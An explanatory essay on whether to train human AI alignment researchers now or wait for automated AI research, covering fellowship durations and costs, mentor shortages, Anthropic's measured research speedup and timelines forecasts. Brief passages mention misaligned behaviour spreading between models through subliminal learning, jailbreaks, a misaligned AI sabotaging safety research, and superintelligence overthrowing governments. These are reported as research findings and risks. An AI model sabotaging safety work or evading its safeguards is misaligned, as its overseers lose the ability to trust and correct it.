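# Whether to train human alignment researchers now or wait for automated research labor

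## What is the choice between training people and waiting for AI?

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and how to check that they do. It is part of AI safety, which also covers misuse, security and public policy. Much of the difficulty comes from how companies train their models. In a standard method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. This works only if the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said in its 2023 announcement *Introducing Superalignment* that people will not be able to do this reliably for systems much smarter than themselves, so the field needs new methods.

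Some of the research consists of experiments. In December 2023, a team at OpenAI released a paper on getting a less powerful AI model to control a more powerful one. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous…* (Kahn, 2024) mentions the paper in an account of the team's end. The smaller model, standing in for a human supervisor, labelled a set of examples with some mistakes. The researchers then trained the larger model, which represented an AI system more capable than its supervisor, on those labels. They could measure the result by counting the larger model's correct answers. If it only copied the smaller model's mistakes, that would be a bad sign for human supervision of smarter systems, but if it was more accurate than the smaller model, researchers would have a result to build on.

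Other alignment research is conceptual, meaning that nobody can yet test it by experiment or formal proof. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws this distinction in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) and gives as one example AI safety via debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, in the hope that exposing a false claim is easier than defending one. In 2018, researchers had to rely mostly on argument to assess whether this would hold for debaters much smarter than the judge. Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly weak record of settling such arguments, citing the lasting disagreements in philosophy and futurism, and this weakness matters a good deal when an AI writes the argument.

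### How people enter the field, and how many there are

A fellowship is a programme, usually a few months long, in which a newcomer does a research project with a mentor. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists programmes that accept applicants from outside the usual university and company routes and pay a stipend or cover costs. Most require neither a doctorate nor earlier publications. A PhD is a university research degree that takes several years and ends in an original thesis. Field-building is the work of recruiting, training and placing people in AI safety, and of building the institutions they need. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, includes fellowships, courses, student groups, shared offices and grantmaking in the term. The training lag is the time between the start of a person's training and their first useful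 independent research. Timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, and someone with "short timelines" expects it soon.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, up from 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 did technical safety work, a category broader than alignment, and 500 did non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. McAleese counted staff at known AI safety organisations, which leaves out people who study the same problems in ordinary university departments or under another label. One commenter reported about 18 technical staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where McAleese's table had 10, and noted that many Chinese groups were missing. Another thought some of the non-technical figures were too high. No later full count has appeared, though Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI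 Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, guessed in March 2026 that the people working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Two field-building organisations, Kairos and Constellation, told 80,000 Hours that around 2,000 research fellows would go through training in 2026, more than three times McAleese's technical headcount. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because a fellowship may last only a few months, but any decision about training concerns more people than the technical field employed in 2025.

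### The idea of handing the research to AI

In April 2022, Jan Leike, a researcher on OpenAI's alignment team, proposed a way around the shortage of people. Leike reasoned that even if people cannot solve the whole alignment problem unaided, they might be able to build an AI system that is capable and aligned enough to speed up alignment research on its more capable successors. Leike called this a minimal viable product for alignment, or alignment MVP, after the business term for the simplest version of a product that does its job. Software works fast and can run in many copies, and judging an idea is often easier than having one, so a person might pick the best of a million machine-made proposals. Leike also thought that lack of talent was the main limit on progress, and automation would let an organisation turn computing power, and therefore money, into research. Leike conceded at the start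 that day-to-day alignment experiments look much like other machine learning research, so an AI system that could do alignment research could probably also do research that makes AI more powerful, and AI might advance just as fast as the safety work.

Carlsmith defines an alignment MVP more strictly, as an AI that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. Carlsmith argues for aiming at one because building it can be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, an AI system far smarter than any person. If people could build the superintelligence by themselves, they could build the MVP too, and would then have its help with the rest. They might still be able to build the MVP even if they could not build the superintelligence by themselves.

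Even a system this good would not necessarily replace every human researcher. Carlsmith uses "hand-off" to mean the point at which people no longer play any meaningful part in keeping the research safe or sound, and an alignment MVP can exist well before that. Human-directed automation is the period in between, when AI does most of the research while people still choose the problems and check the results. If people must approve each result before the next step, however, the research can go no faster than they can read, and much of the gain disappears. Carlsmith answers that the AI systems could continue working while people evaluate the results, and that people would need to step in only when they find a fault.

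OpenAI turned the idea into a programme on 5 July 2023, when it announced a Superalignment team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's cofounder and chief scientist. The goal was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", meaning an AI agent that proposes alignment methods, runs the experiments and reports the results with little human help. The introduction to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview from the same month, describes the plan as working out how to build a trustworthy researcher of this kind, then using it to solve the remaining problems. OpenAI gave itself four years, until July 2027, and promised the effort 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far.

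Under the announced plan, the team would first develop training methods for tasks that people find hard to judge, using AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems. It would then search automatically for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside the models. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its techniques caught them. In the same announcement, OpenAI invited successful machine learning researchers who had never worked on alignment to switch fields, so even the plan to automate the research began with recruiting people.

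The team lasted about ten months. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI disbanded the group and told its roughly 25 remaining staff that they would move to other work in the company. Fortune (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that the company would fold the team into its broader research. Half a dozen sources told Kahn that the team never received anything close to the promised 20%, and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Most said the problem worsened after the board tried and failed to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, though one said it had existed from the start. Leike wrote publicly that the team had at times been "struggling for compute". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that they were grateful for Leike's work and that safety required rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop. Kahn interpreted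 this as a shift from theory about future models to testing the models then in development.

The team's breakup, amid resignations and a dispute over resources, did not test whether an automated alignment researcher could work. It does show a risk of waiting, because a plan that relies on AI labor also relies on somebody supplying the computing power when the time comes, and in this case a public promise was not enough. The goal of automating research has outlasted the team. Lermen (2026) cites a prediction by OpenAI's current chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, of an autonomous AI research intern by late 2026 and a fully automated research system by 2028, and AI agents have already carried out alignment experiments of their own.

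### The case for stopping and the case for training

In November 2024, Bilal Chughtai published *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the alignment field argues in public. The post is listed in the forum's *AI Alignment Fieldbuilding* index. On 13 June 2025, S. Alex Bradt asked on the same forum, "Under what conditions should humans stop pursuing technical AI safety careers?" This is the clearest early statement of the case against training, but LessWrong's *AI-Assisted Alignment* index shows it with only six points and no comments, so it had little influence.

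Bradt assumed for the sake of argument that an alignment MVP is possible and asked what would follow for newcomers. If a company released one tomorrow, running a training fellowship this summer would make little sense. Bradt did not expect one that soon, but the same reasoning applies to any skill that AI picks up before the trainee does. For example, a person might spend years learning to invent and test ways of controlling AI systems, and finish after AI systems had begun to do it better. Bradt allowed that people might still work usefully alongside AI for weeks to years, but doubted that there would be many jobs managing fleets of AI researchers, or that beginners should get them. On this view, newcomers would do more good elsewhere, for instance by pressing AI companies to build a safe automated researcher, use it on alignment and apply its findings before they build something they cannot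 control.

Bradt limited the argument to training new researchers, and mostly agreed that research already under way keeps some of its value even if AI arrives soon. Bradt also noted that the argument fails if an alignment MVP is impossible, because people would then have to keep working on the problem until they solve it or lose control of AI.

A related view holds that most alignment work done today is marginal. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* criticises this view but grants it a certain logic. The post traces it to the expectation that AI will come to dominate the field, in which case people should study how to extract research safely from future AI systems instead of doing it slowly by hand. The value of training more people depends largely on which model in the post's title is right. Suppose that AI systems eventually do a thousand times as much research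 as people have done. If the two amounts add up, doubling the human part raises the total by about 0.1 percent, and training more people hardly matters. But if human work multiplies what the AI systems achieve, by giving them better problems or catching their errors, doubling it doubles the result.

People who favour training now think trained researchers will make automated ones more useful. They argue that automated researchers will need direction and checking from people who have worked in the field long enough to know its problems, past failures and open disputes in detail. These people will also need research taste, the ability to judge which questions and methods are worth pursuing before the results are in. Both take time to develop, so training has to start before the automated researchers arrive. Carlsmith, though not writing about careers, offers some support by noting that alignment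 is a young field with few experts who can give feedback on an AI system's work, and that this scarcity could itself hold automation back. The need for trained people is probably greatest in conceptual research, where no experiment will show that an elegant argument is wrong.

*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* adds that even a hopelessly incomplete line of research is useful, because future automated researchers could continue it. Without it, people would have to rely more on the AI systems' own judgement about what to study. This is a fairly strong argument for doing research now, but it supports training someone new only if that person gets far enough in the time left to produce something worth continuing.

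In 2026 notes on how AI companies automate safety work, David Africa reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, named insufficient context and tools among its remaining obstacles. The lack of context could support either side. It seems to favor training people who have the context, but Anthropic's remedy was shared documents and tooling, and if documents can hold most of what an experienced researcher knows, AI systems can read them too.

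Both sides agree that today's experts are valuable. They disagree about whether automated research will need more people to direct it than the field already has, and whether someone who starts training now can learn to direct it before that need has passed.

### What "waiting" can mean

Advice to wait is ambiguous, because a training programme, a student and a foundation each have something different to hold back.

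In its most drastic form, waiting for AI means training nobody new. Field-builders would close their fellowships and courses. This would be right only if AI soon took over most of the research and there were enough existing experts to supervise it. Closing the programmes is also hard to undo, because if the forecast turned out wrong, the field would have to rebuild them and then wait for new researchers to be trained.

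A milder policy is to train people only by short routes. It would keep fellowships of a few months and efforts to move experienced machine learning researchers, like those OpenAI sought in 2023, into alignment, but it would discourage students from starting a PhD for the sake of alignment. This suits someone who expects human researchers to stay useful for another year or two but not for five. Its weakness is that a few months may be too short to give a newcomer deep context, which is the main thing advocates of training say automated researchers will lack.

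For a funder, waiting can mean saving money to buy AI labor later, when the same sum might pay for far more research. This idea builds on Leike's point that automation turns money into alignment progress. The funder can still spend the savings on people if AI disappoints. But the money can come too late if the important decisions are made before the funder starts to spend it, and the history of the Superalignment team suggests that computing power may be hard to get even for those who were promised it. A foundation can also do both, saving half its budget and spending the other half on fellowships, while a student who enters a PhD programme commits several years at once.

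## How long does it take to train an alignment researcher?

Someone with a solid technical background can often reach a first research job in AI safety after about a year of training, though this is an estimate. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* (2026), a guide on LessWrong, puts the career change at several months in a good case and a year or more at the median, based on its author's own judgement. The lengths of individual programmes are more certain because their organisers publish the dates, and adding them up gives a similar answer.

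### From first contact to a first job

People often hear about the field well before they start training. In 2023 Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had most influenced their careers. Asya Bergal, who works on the funder's grants for recruitment and training, reports in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) that a quarter named a university group among their top four influences and a fifth named 80,000 Hours. These shares may be too high because the funder found some respondents through the organisations that recruit people. They also mostly reflect the years 2020 to 2022.

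The usual next step is an introductory course. BlueDot Impact runs online courses of 25 to 40 hours, which a student can finish in one intensive week or spread over several. Engineers who want to move into alignment may then take ARENA, a technical bootcamp in London that lasts four to five weeks, according to Larkin.

The next step is supervised research. SPAR is an unpaid, remote, part-time programme that pairs beginners with a mentor for three months. It does not require research experience, and most of its projects take 5 to 20 hours a week. The *Roadmap* warns that people will probably need several part-time fellowships in a row to get a strong publication.

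The full-time fellowships pay a stipend. MATS, the largest of them, runs for 12 weeks in its January 2027 round. Anthropic's fellowship lasts four months, and Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* lasts five. MATS fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026* page, roughly 80% of those who applied in recent rounds got one.

Taking all these steps in turn would take 31 weeks, with one week at BlueDot, five at ARENA, thirteen at SPAR and twelve at MATS. The extension would bring the total to 57 to 83 weeks, or roughly 13 to 19 months. Few people do all of them. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of 647 alumni profiles from nine fellowships, found only 80 people who had done another fellowship first. The *Roadmap* tells machine learning researchers who already have several publications to apply straight to the top fellowships or to full-time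 jobs.

However, this total leaves out the time applicants spend waiting. MATS closed applications for its January 2027 round on 6 September 2026, 19 weeks before the start, so the wait is longer than the fellowship. Most applicants are also rejected. The *Roadmap* gives an acceptance rate of about 5% for one recent MATS round, and at most 1.6% for an Anthropic round with 32 participants and more than 2,000 applicants. MATS says it routinely accepts people who have applied many times, and each attempt adds months.

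Most MATS fellows have already spent years in some other kind of training. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, said in the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that the median fellow is 27. About 15% already have a PhD, and 20% have no bachelor's degree. He added that fellows with earlier research experience do much better on average. The twelve weeks at MATS are therefore mostly the time it takes to redirect existing skill towards safety, and are a poor guide to how long it takes to train a researcher from scratch.

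A PhD assumes less prior training. It usually takes three to four years in Britain and five or six in the United States, though these are customary lengths rather than data on alignment students. Even a British PhD takes about twice as long as the whole sequence of courses and fellowships above.

### What a place costs

Three of the fellowships publish what they provide for each person. The figures below are their monthly or weekly rates multiplied by the length of the programme. The figure for Anthropic's stipend, $3,850 a week, is from the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* listing.

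| Fellowship | Length | Stipend | Computing budget | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 12 weeks | $19,200 | $24,000 | $43,200 |
| Astra (Constellation) | 5 months | $42,000 | about $75,000 | about $117,000 |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | about $65,000 | about $60,000 | about $125,000 |

The MATS total could reach about $67,000, because the program's latest call for applications offers technical fellows up to $16,000 a month for computing. However, Kidd said that most MATS fellows spend far less than their computing budgets allow. The totals also leave out staff, offices, mentors' time, and the housing, meals and travel that MATS covers. A fellow who stays for the MATS extension receives another $7,680 a month, or between $46,000 and $92,000 over the whole extension.

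### How many go on to safety work

Most people who finish a selective fellowship stay in the field. MATS has 631 alumni and reports that 75% of those who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security. Kidd earlier reported that 80% of 446 fellows had permanent jobs in AI safety, but this figure included some independent researchers living on grants.

The figure with the clearest method comes from a 2024 MATS survey of alumni from its first four rounds, which 72 people (46%) answered. Of these, 78% were working on alignment, 49% in a job or internship and 29% independently. The share among all alumni could range from 36%, if none of those who didn't reply worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but people who have left a field have less reason to answer its surveys, so the true share was probably below 78%. An analysis of MATS's 2025 alumni survey,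 which 123 people volunteered to answer, warns of the same bias and treats the answers as an upper bound on the programme's effect.

Introductory courses lead to safety work less often. 80,000 Hours reports that BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people and that nearly 1,000 of them (about one in seven) now have full-time AI safety roles. BlueDot advertises that 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months of finishing a course, but these may well include roles outside AI safety.

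Anthropic has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025, and over 35% of those in past cohorts later joined the company full-time to work on safety. Anthropic says it has helped many more get safety jobs elsewhere but gives no number, so 35% is a minimum for the share who went into safety work. Constellation reports that over 80% of Astra's first cohort now have full-time safety roles but doesn't give the cohort's size.

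These figures don't show what difference the training made, because the programmes choose people who were already likely to succeed. The *Roadmap* reports, based on anecdote, that the typical full-time fellow already had a first-author paper at a leading machine learning conference, or something comparable, when admitted. Many such people would have found safety work anyway, perhaps a year later. A fair test would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place, and none of the figures above comes from such a comparison.

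80,000 Hours assumes, for illustration, that BlueDot's courses made each of those nearly 1,000 people only about 10% more likely to join the field, which would credit BlueDot with nearly 100 careers. At 2%, it would be about 20. The case for crediting training is stronger for some individuals. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research to test AI systems for deception, told Bergal that the organisation "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS".

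### Research done during training

Fellows publish while they train, so a long training period delays less research than it would if they produced nothing until the end. Over 65% of Anthropic's fellows have published work from their fellowship. In one project, fellows studied subliminal learning, a risk for developers who train one model on another's output. They trained a "student" model on number sequences generated by a "teacher" model that preferred owls, and the student came to prefer owls too. Misaligned behaviour passed from teacher to student in the same way, even after the researchers rigorously filtered the data, but only when both models had the same base model.

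An earlier fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) after seeing only a handful of examples. Anthropic made this method a key part of the protections on its released models. PhD students also publish before they finish, and a machine learning thesis often consists largely of already published papers.

Most of this work is supervised, however. Anthropic's mentors propose the projects, and the fellows choose among them and shape them with their mentor. A paper finished in the fourth month shows that a fellow can carry out a good project, but not yet that they can do so independently.

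### From useful work to leading an agenda

In the discussion below the post, Bergal writes that many people do useful work within a year of getting involved, including some university students. Bergal bases this on years of grantmaking, not a count, and includes policy and organising as well as research. Some of the careers Bergal describes started very fast. Max Nadeau, then a student, had three weeks to learn the material before helping to teach a machine learning bootcamp at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which led to an internship there.

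Other researchers had less productive first years. Neel Nanda, now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent the year after university on three AI safety internships. Nanda described the first as "kind of useless impact wise" and said the second was not particularly impactful either, though it taught real skills. Nanda found the right kind of research only later, in a job at Anthropic with an experienced mentor.

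Leading a research agenda, which means choosing the problems that a whole team works on, generally takes longer. Hobbhahn received a book about superintelligence in the first week of university in 2015, studied cognitive science, computer science and machine learning, and then began a PhD. Hobbhahn started safety research on the side in 2022, paused the PhD, joined MATS in early 2023 and then founded Apollo. The founding came about eight years after Hobbhahn first encountered the topic, but little more than a year after the first safety research. Which figure counts as the training lag depends on whether the person already knows how to do research. Bergal picked these stories because the people succeeded, so they show what is possible rather than typical.

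Few programmes train people for this stage. According to Larkin, the MATS Residency pays researchers $155,000 to $285,000 a year to pursue their own agenda for 6 to 24 months, and takes at most 30 people a year. For roles outside research, senior professionals interviewed for *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* thought that an experienced manager could learn enough about AI safety in weeks, while the judgement that senior roles need takes years or even decades to develop. If research is similar, a programme can quickly teach the subject to people who already have that judgement, but can do little to help others develop it faster.

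### How mentors limit the numbers

Kairos and Constellation estimate 2,000 research fellows in 2026, plus about 300 people in other roles. The 2,000 probably includes part-time places, so fewer people may be training full-time than the figure suggests. SPAR, a part-time program run by Kairos, takes more than 400 mentees in each of two rounds a year, according to a Kairos job advertisement, so it alone could account for two-fifths of the fellows. The estimate may also count people twice if they do two fellowships in a year.

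Each of these people needs a supervisor. MATS tells fellows to expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, and two or three hours is not uncommon at the Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical group that hosts some fellows. That comes to 12 to 36 hours over 12 weeks. A fellow works 40 hours a week, or 480 in total, so each hour of mentoring supports about 13 to 40 hours of research.

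At 12 hours each, supervising 2,000 fellows would take only 24,000 hours, roughly what a dozen people work in a year. But mentors also review applications, hold interviews, plan projects and answer questions between meetings, and each of them takes only a few trainees. MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in a round, and SPAR has more than 130 mentors with about three mentees each. At SPAR's ratio, 2,000 fellows would need about 650 mentoring positions, and at MATS's ratio nearly 1,700. Both figures exceed the roughly 600 technical staff McAleese counted. A mentor can serve in several rounds a year, and some come from universities that McAleese left out, so the figures are possible, but they imply that a large part of the field is already teaching.

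Programmes have found ways to reduce how much time each fellow needs from a mentor. MATS employs research managers who meet most fellows every week and help when a project gets stuck, and in some of its groups a postdoctoral researcher or PhD student gives further feedback. Supervision is also scarce where fellows look for jobs. Kidd said that managers at OpenAI may have 10 to 20 people reporting to them, and that one person on Anthropic's alignment team had 18. Employers therefore consider whether a new hire is worth the extra supervision, and they prefer people who can soon manage others.

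Training also produces mentors. SPAR typically looks for mentors with about as much research experience as a late-stage PhD student or a MATS fellow. At the pace described above, a person who starts an introductory course today could supervise beginners in a year to a year and a half. If the field stopped training people now, it would start to run short of new mentors around then.

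## When might AI do most alignment research?

AI may match the best human AI researchers as early as 2027, before someone who starts training today could finish the full sequence of courses and fellowships. But most forecasts are about AI research in general, and alignment research could take longer to automate.

People who argue about automation often confuse three dates. The entry-level date is when AI does most of what a new researcher does, such as running an experiment that a mentor has proposed. The expert date is when AI matches the best alignment researchers, including at choosing problems and judging arguments that no experiment can settle. An alignment MVP would arrive around then. The deadline is the date by which people must finish the alignment work because much stronger AI is about to arrive.

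Suppose the entry-level date falls in 2027, the expert date in 2033 and the deadline at the end of 2029. When a student starts a four-year PhD in October 2027, AI already runs the routine experiments. In 2031 the student might still be useful, because they can spot a flaw in a safety argument that every AI system has missed. But if a company relied on that argument when it built a much stronger system in 2029, the discovery would come two years too late. If the deadline were in 2035 instead, the discovery would come four years before it.

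The expert date could also come after the deadline, as it does in this example. The plan to hand alignment research to AI works only if the expert date comes early enough before the deadline for the AI systems to do the work.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026),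 METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, this number has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

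METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to messier work. This caveat applies to conceptual alignment research, which has few clear answers. The index also measures how capable the models are, not how much alignment research they can do, so METR's finding is better evidence of how fast the deadline is approaching than of the expert date.

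Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it was confidential and could help rival companies move faster. The redactions cover, among other things, METR's reasons for attributing most of the current speedup to AI and its analysis of possible bottlenecks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that the full case is stronger than the public one. It may be, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

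If overall progress has doubled, researchers must have sped up by much more. Cotra (2026) estimates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and researchers find better methods. If each normally contributes half of the improvement, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, progress in methods has to triple for total progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

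Finding better methods takes both labor and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, in which case progress rises with the square root of labor, and making progress two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much labor. Better methods also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the estimate to roughly ten times as much labor. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times.

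People still direct most of the work, which is close to human-directed automation. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, projected from this trend that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. This projection is uncertain because it extends a trend that had barely begun in February by more than a year.

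### What forecasters expect

METR's report changed some forecasts within days. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They work at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. A company has a Superhuman AI Researcher when it would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. The date this happens is in effect the expert date for AI research as a whole. Before METR's report, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, gave a Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

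The group's forecasts had already moved a long way that year. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This is the group's closest milestone to the entry-level date, since much of a new researcher's work is writing code. By November, the group expected fully automated research sooner than Kokotajlo had expected automated coding in April. If someone plans a year of training around such a forecast, it is likely to change before the year is over.

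The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also revised a forecast that month. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. The first forecast concerns the expert date for AI research, and the second is closer to the deadline.

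Patel's main reason is how quickly AI has advanced in mathematics, where it has solved problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is still little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI companies don't need AI to do this, because they mostly want to know whether a new method works, and they can test that. This reply is fairly convincing for research that makes models more capable, but weaker for conceptual alignment research, where much of the difficulty is in asking the right question and researchers can't run a test to settle the answer.

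Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait, and gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation in the podcast episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Patel's summary does not define "full automation", but the term seems to cover far more than research. AI would presumably reach the entry-level and expert thresholds earlier, so 2040 is best treated as a late limit for both. Erdil doubts that AI systems could improve themselves rapidly on a fixed supply of computing power, and gives about a 20% chance that such a feedback loop produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo, the other guest, puts the chance above 50%.

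The alignment researcher Paul Christiano is also worried about the near term. Dwarkesh Patel summarizes his view as a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). That deadline would leave little time for anyone who begins training now.

Surveyed experts were more cautious. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a study by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute in which experts gave a 20% chance that AI research and development would go three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, gave 8%. METR has since estimated a doubling of speed at one leading company, so these probabilities now look low.

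Recent experience suggests giving less weight to forecasts of slow progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared earlier forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters had underestimated progress the most. AI experts and Todd had also underestimated it, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. But 18 months is a short record, and the people who were right about benchmarks may still be wrong about research with no clear measure of success.

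### Will alignment research be automated later?

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* predicts that most kinds of capabilities research (work that makes AI more powerful) will speed up tenfold before safety research does. A tenfold speedup means that a field makes as much progress in one year as it would in ten at today's pace. In one of the essay's illustrative scenarios, capabilities research reaches this speed in 2030 and alignment research in 2032, by which time alignment has fallen far behind.

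One author scored five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where a higher score means that AI can speed up the work more easily. The scores combine the author's ratings with those of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. The weighted average was 6.45 for capabilities research and 5.21 for safety research.

Feedback matters most to the author's conclusion. Researchers working on training efficiency can measure whether a model reaches the same performance with less computing power, and developers can use the same measurement to train AI systems to do the work. Alignment theory has no comparable test, and it scores 1.38 on feedback, compared with 9.12 for training efficiency. Capabilities research also relies more on engineering than on new insights, and current AI systems are better at engineering. Companies have a stronger commercial incentive to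 automate capabilities research, and a misaligned AI system would have more reason to sabotage safety research than capabilities research.

The scores for individual areas of safety and capabilities research overlap considerably, which the averages don't show. Testing models for dangerous capabilities scores 5.93, and AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, scores 5.78. Both are above the 5.37 for improving pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, where progress depends heavily on computing power. Alignment theory scores lowest, at 4.04. AI may therefore speed up the more experimental parts of safety research at about the same time as capabilities research, and speed up theory later.

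The result also depends on weights that the author admits are uncertain. By the published scores, feedback accounts for 1.18 of the 1.24 points between the two averages. Dependence on computing power offsets 1.05 points of this, because safety research needs less of it. Doubling the weight on computing power would shrink the gap to less than 0.2 points. Cotra's estimate gives some reason to raise that weight, since it implies that roughly ten times as much labor has only doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. Alignment research that needs little computing power might gain more from the same labor.

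But adding up weighted scores may also make alignment theory look easier to automate than it is. Alignment theory scores 10 out of 10 for needing little computing power, which offsets much of its very low score on feedback. Yet producing many proofs or arguments with little computing power would be of little use if nobody could tell which ones were sound.

One commenter also objected that capabilities research will lose some of its advantage in feedback as AI improves. If a model can already do most tasks that take a week, the obvious way to test a better one is on even longer tasks, and researchers must wait for the results. The commenter thinks many safety experiments could stay short. Some capabilities research is an exception, such as work on training efficiency, where researchers hold the model's ability constant and measure the cost.

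The author spent about a week on the forecast and warns that a large enough advance in AI could speed up every area almost at once. The scores also leave out how easily researchers could divide the work among many AI systems, and where it would have to wait for human decisions. The essay makes a good case that alignment theory will lag, but gives little basis for estimating by how many years.

### What a slowdown would add

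If alignment research does lag, slowing capabilities research is the most direct way to gain time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued in September for a slowdown to let work on preventing risks keep up, and suggested that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

Anthropic's first steps would add much less than that. It has put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the AI Futures Project's model, though Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer. The effect is small because the company's other research continues during the pretraining delay.

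Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Häggström (2026) quotes this commitment in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* and considers it hopelessly inadequate. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this up throughout the period of rapid progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

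Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay fully automated AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and assume the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Using the same group's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. The delay is limited because researchers continue working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker.

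Two months is less than the 12 weeks of a MATS fellowship, and even five months would not cover the full sequence of training. As worded, though, Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to capabilities research, so its alignment researchers could use each new model from the first day and get a short head start. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* proposes that a company apply a new model only to safety research for a month.

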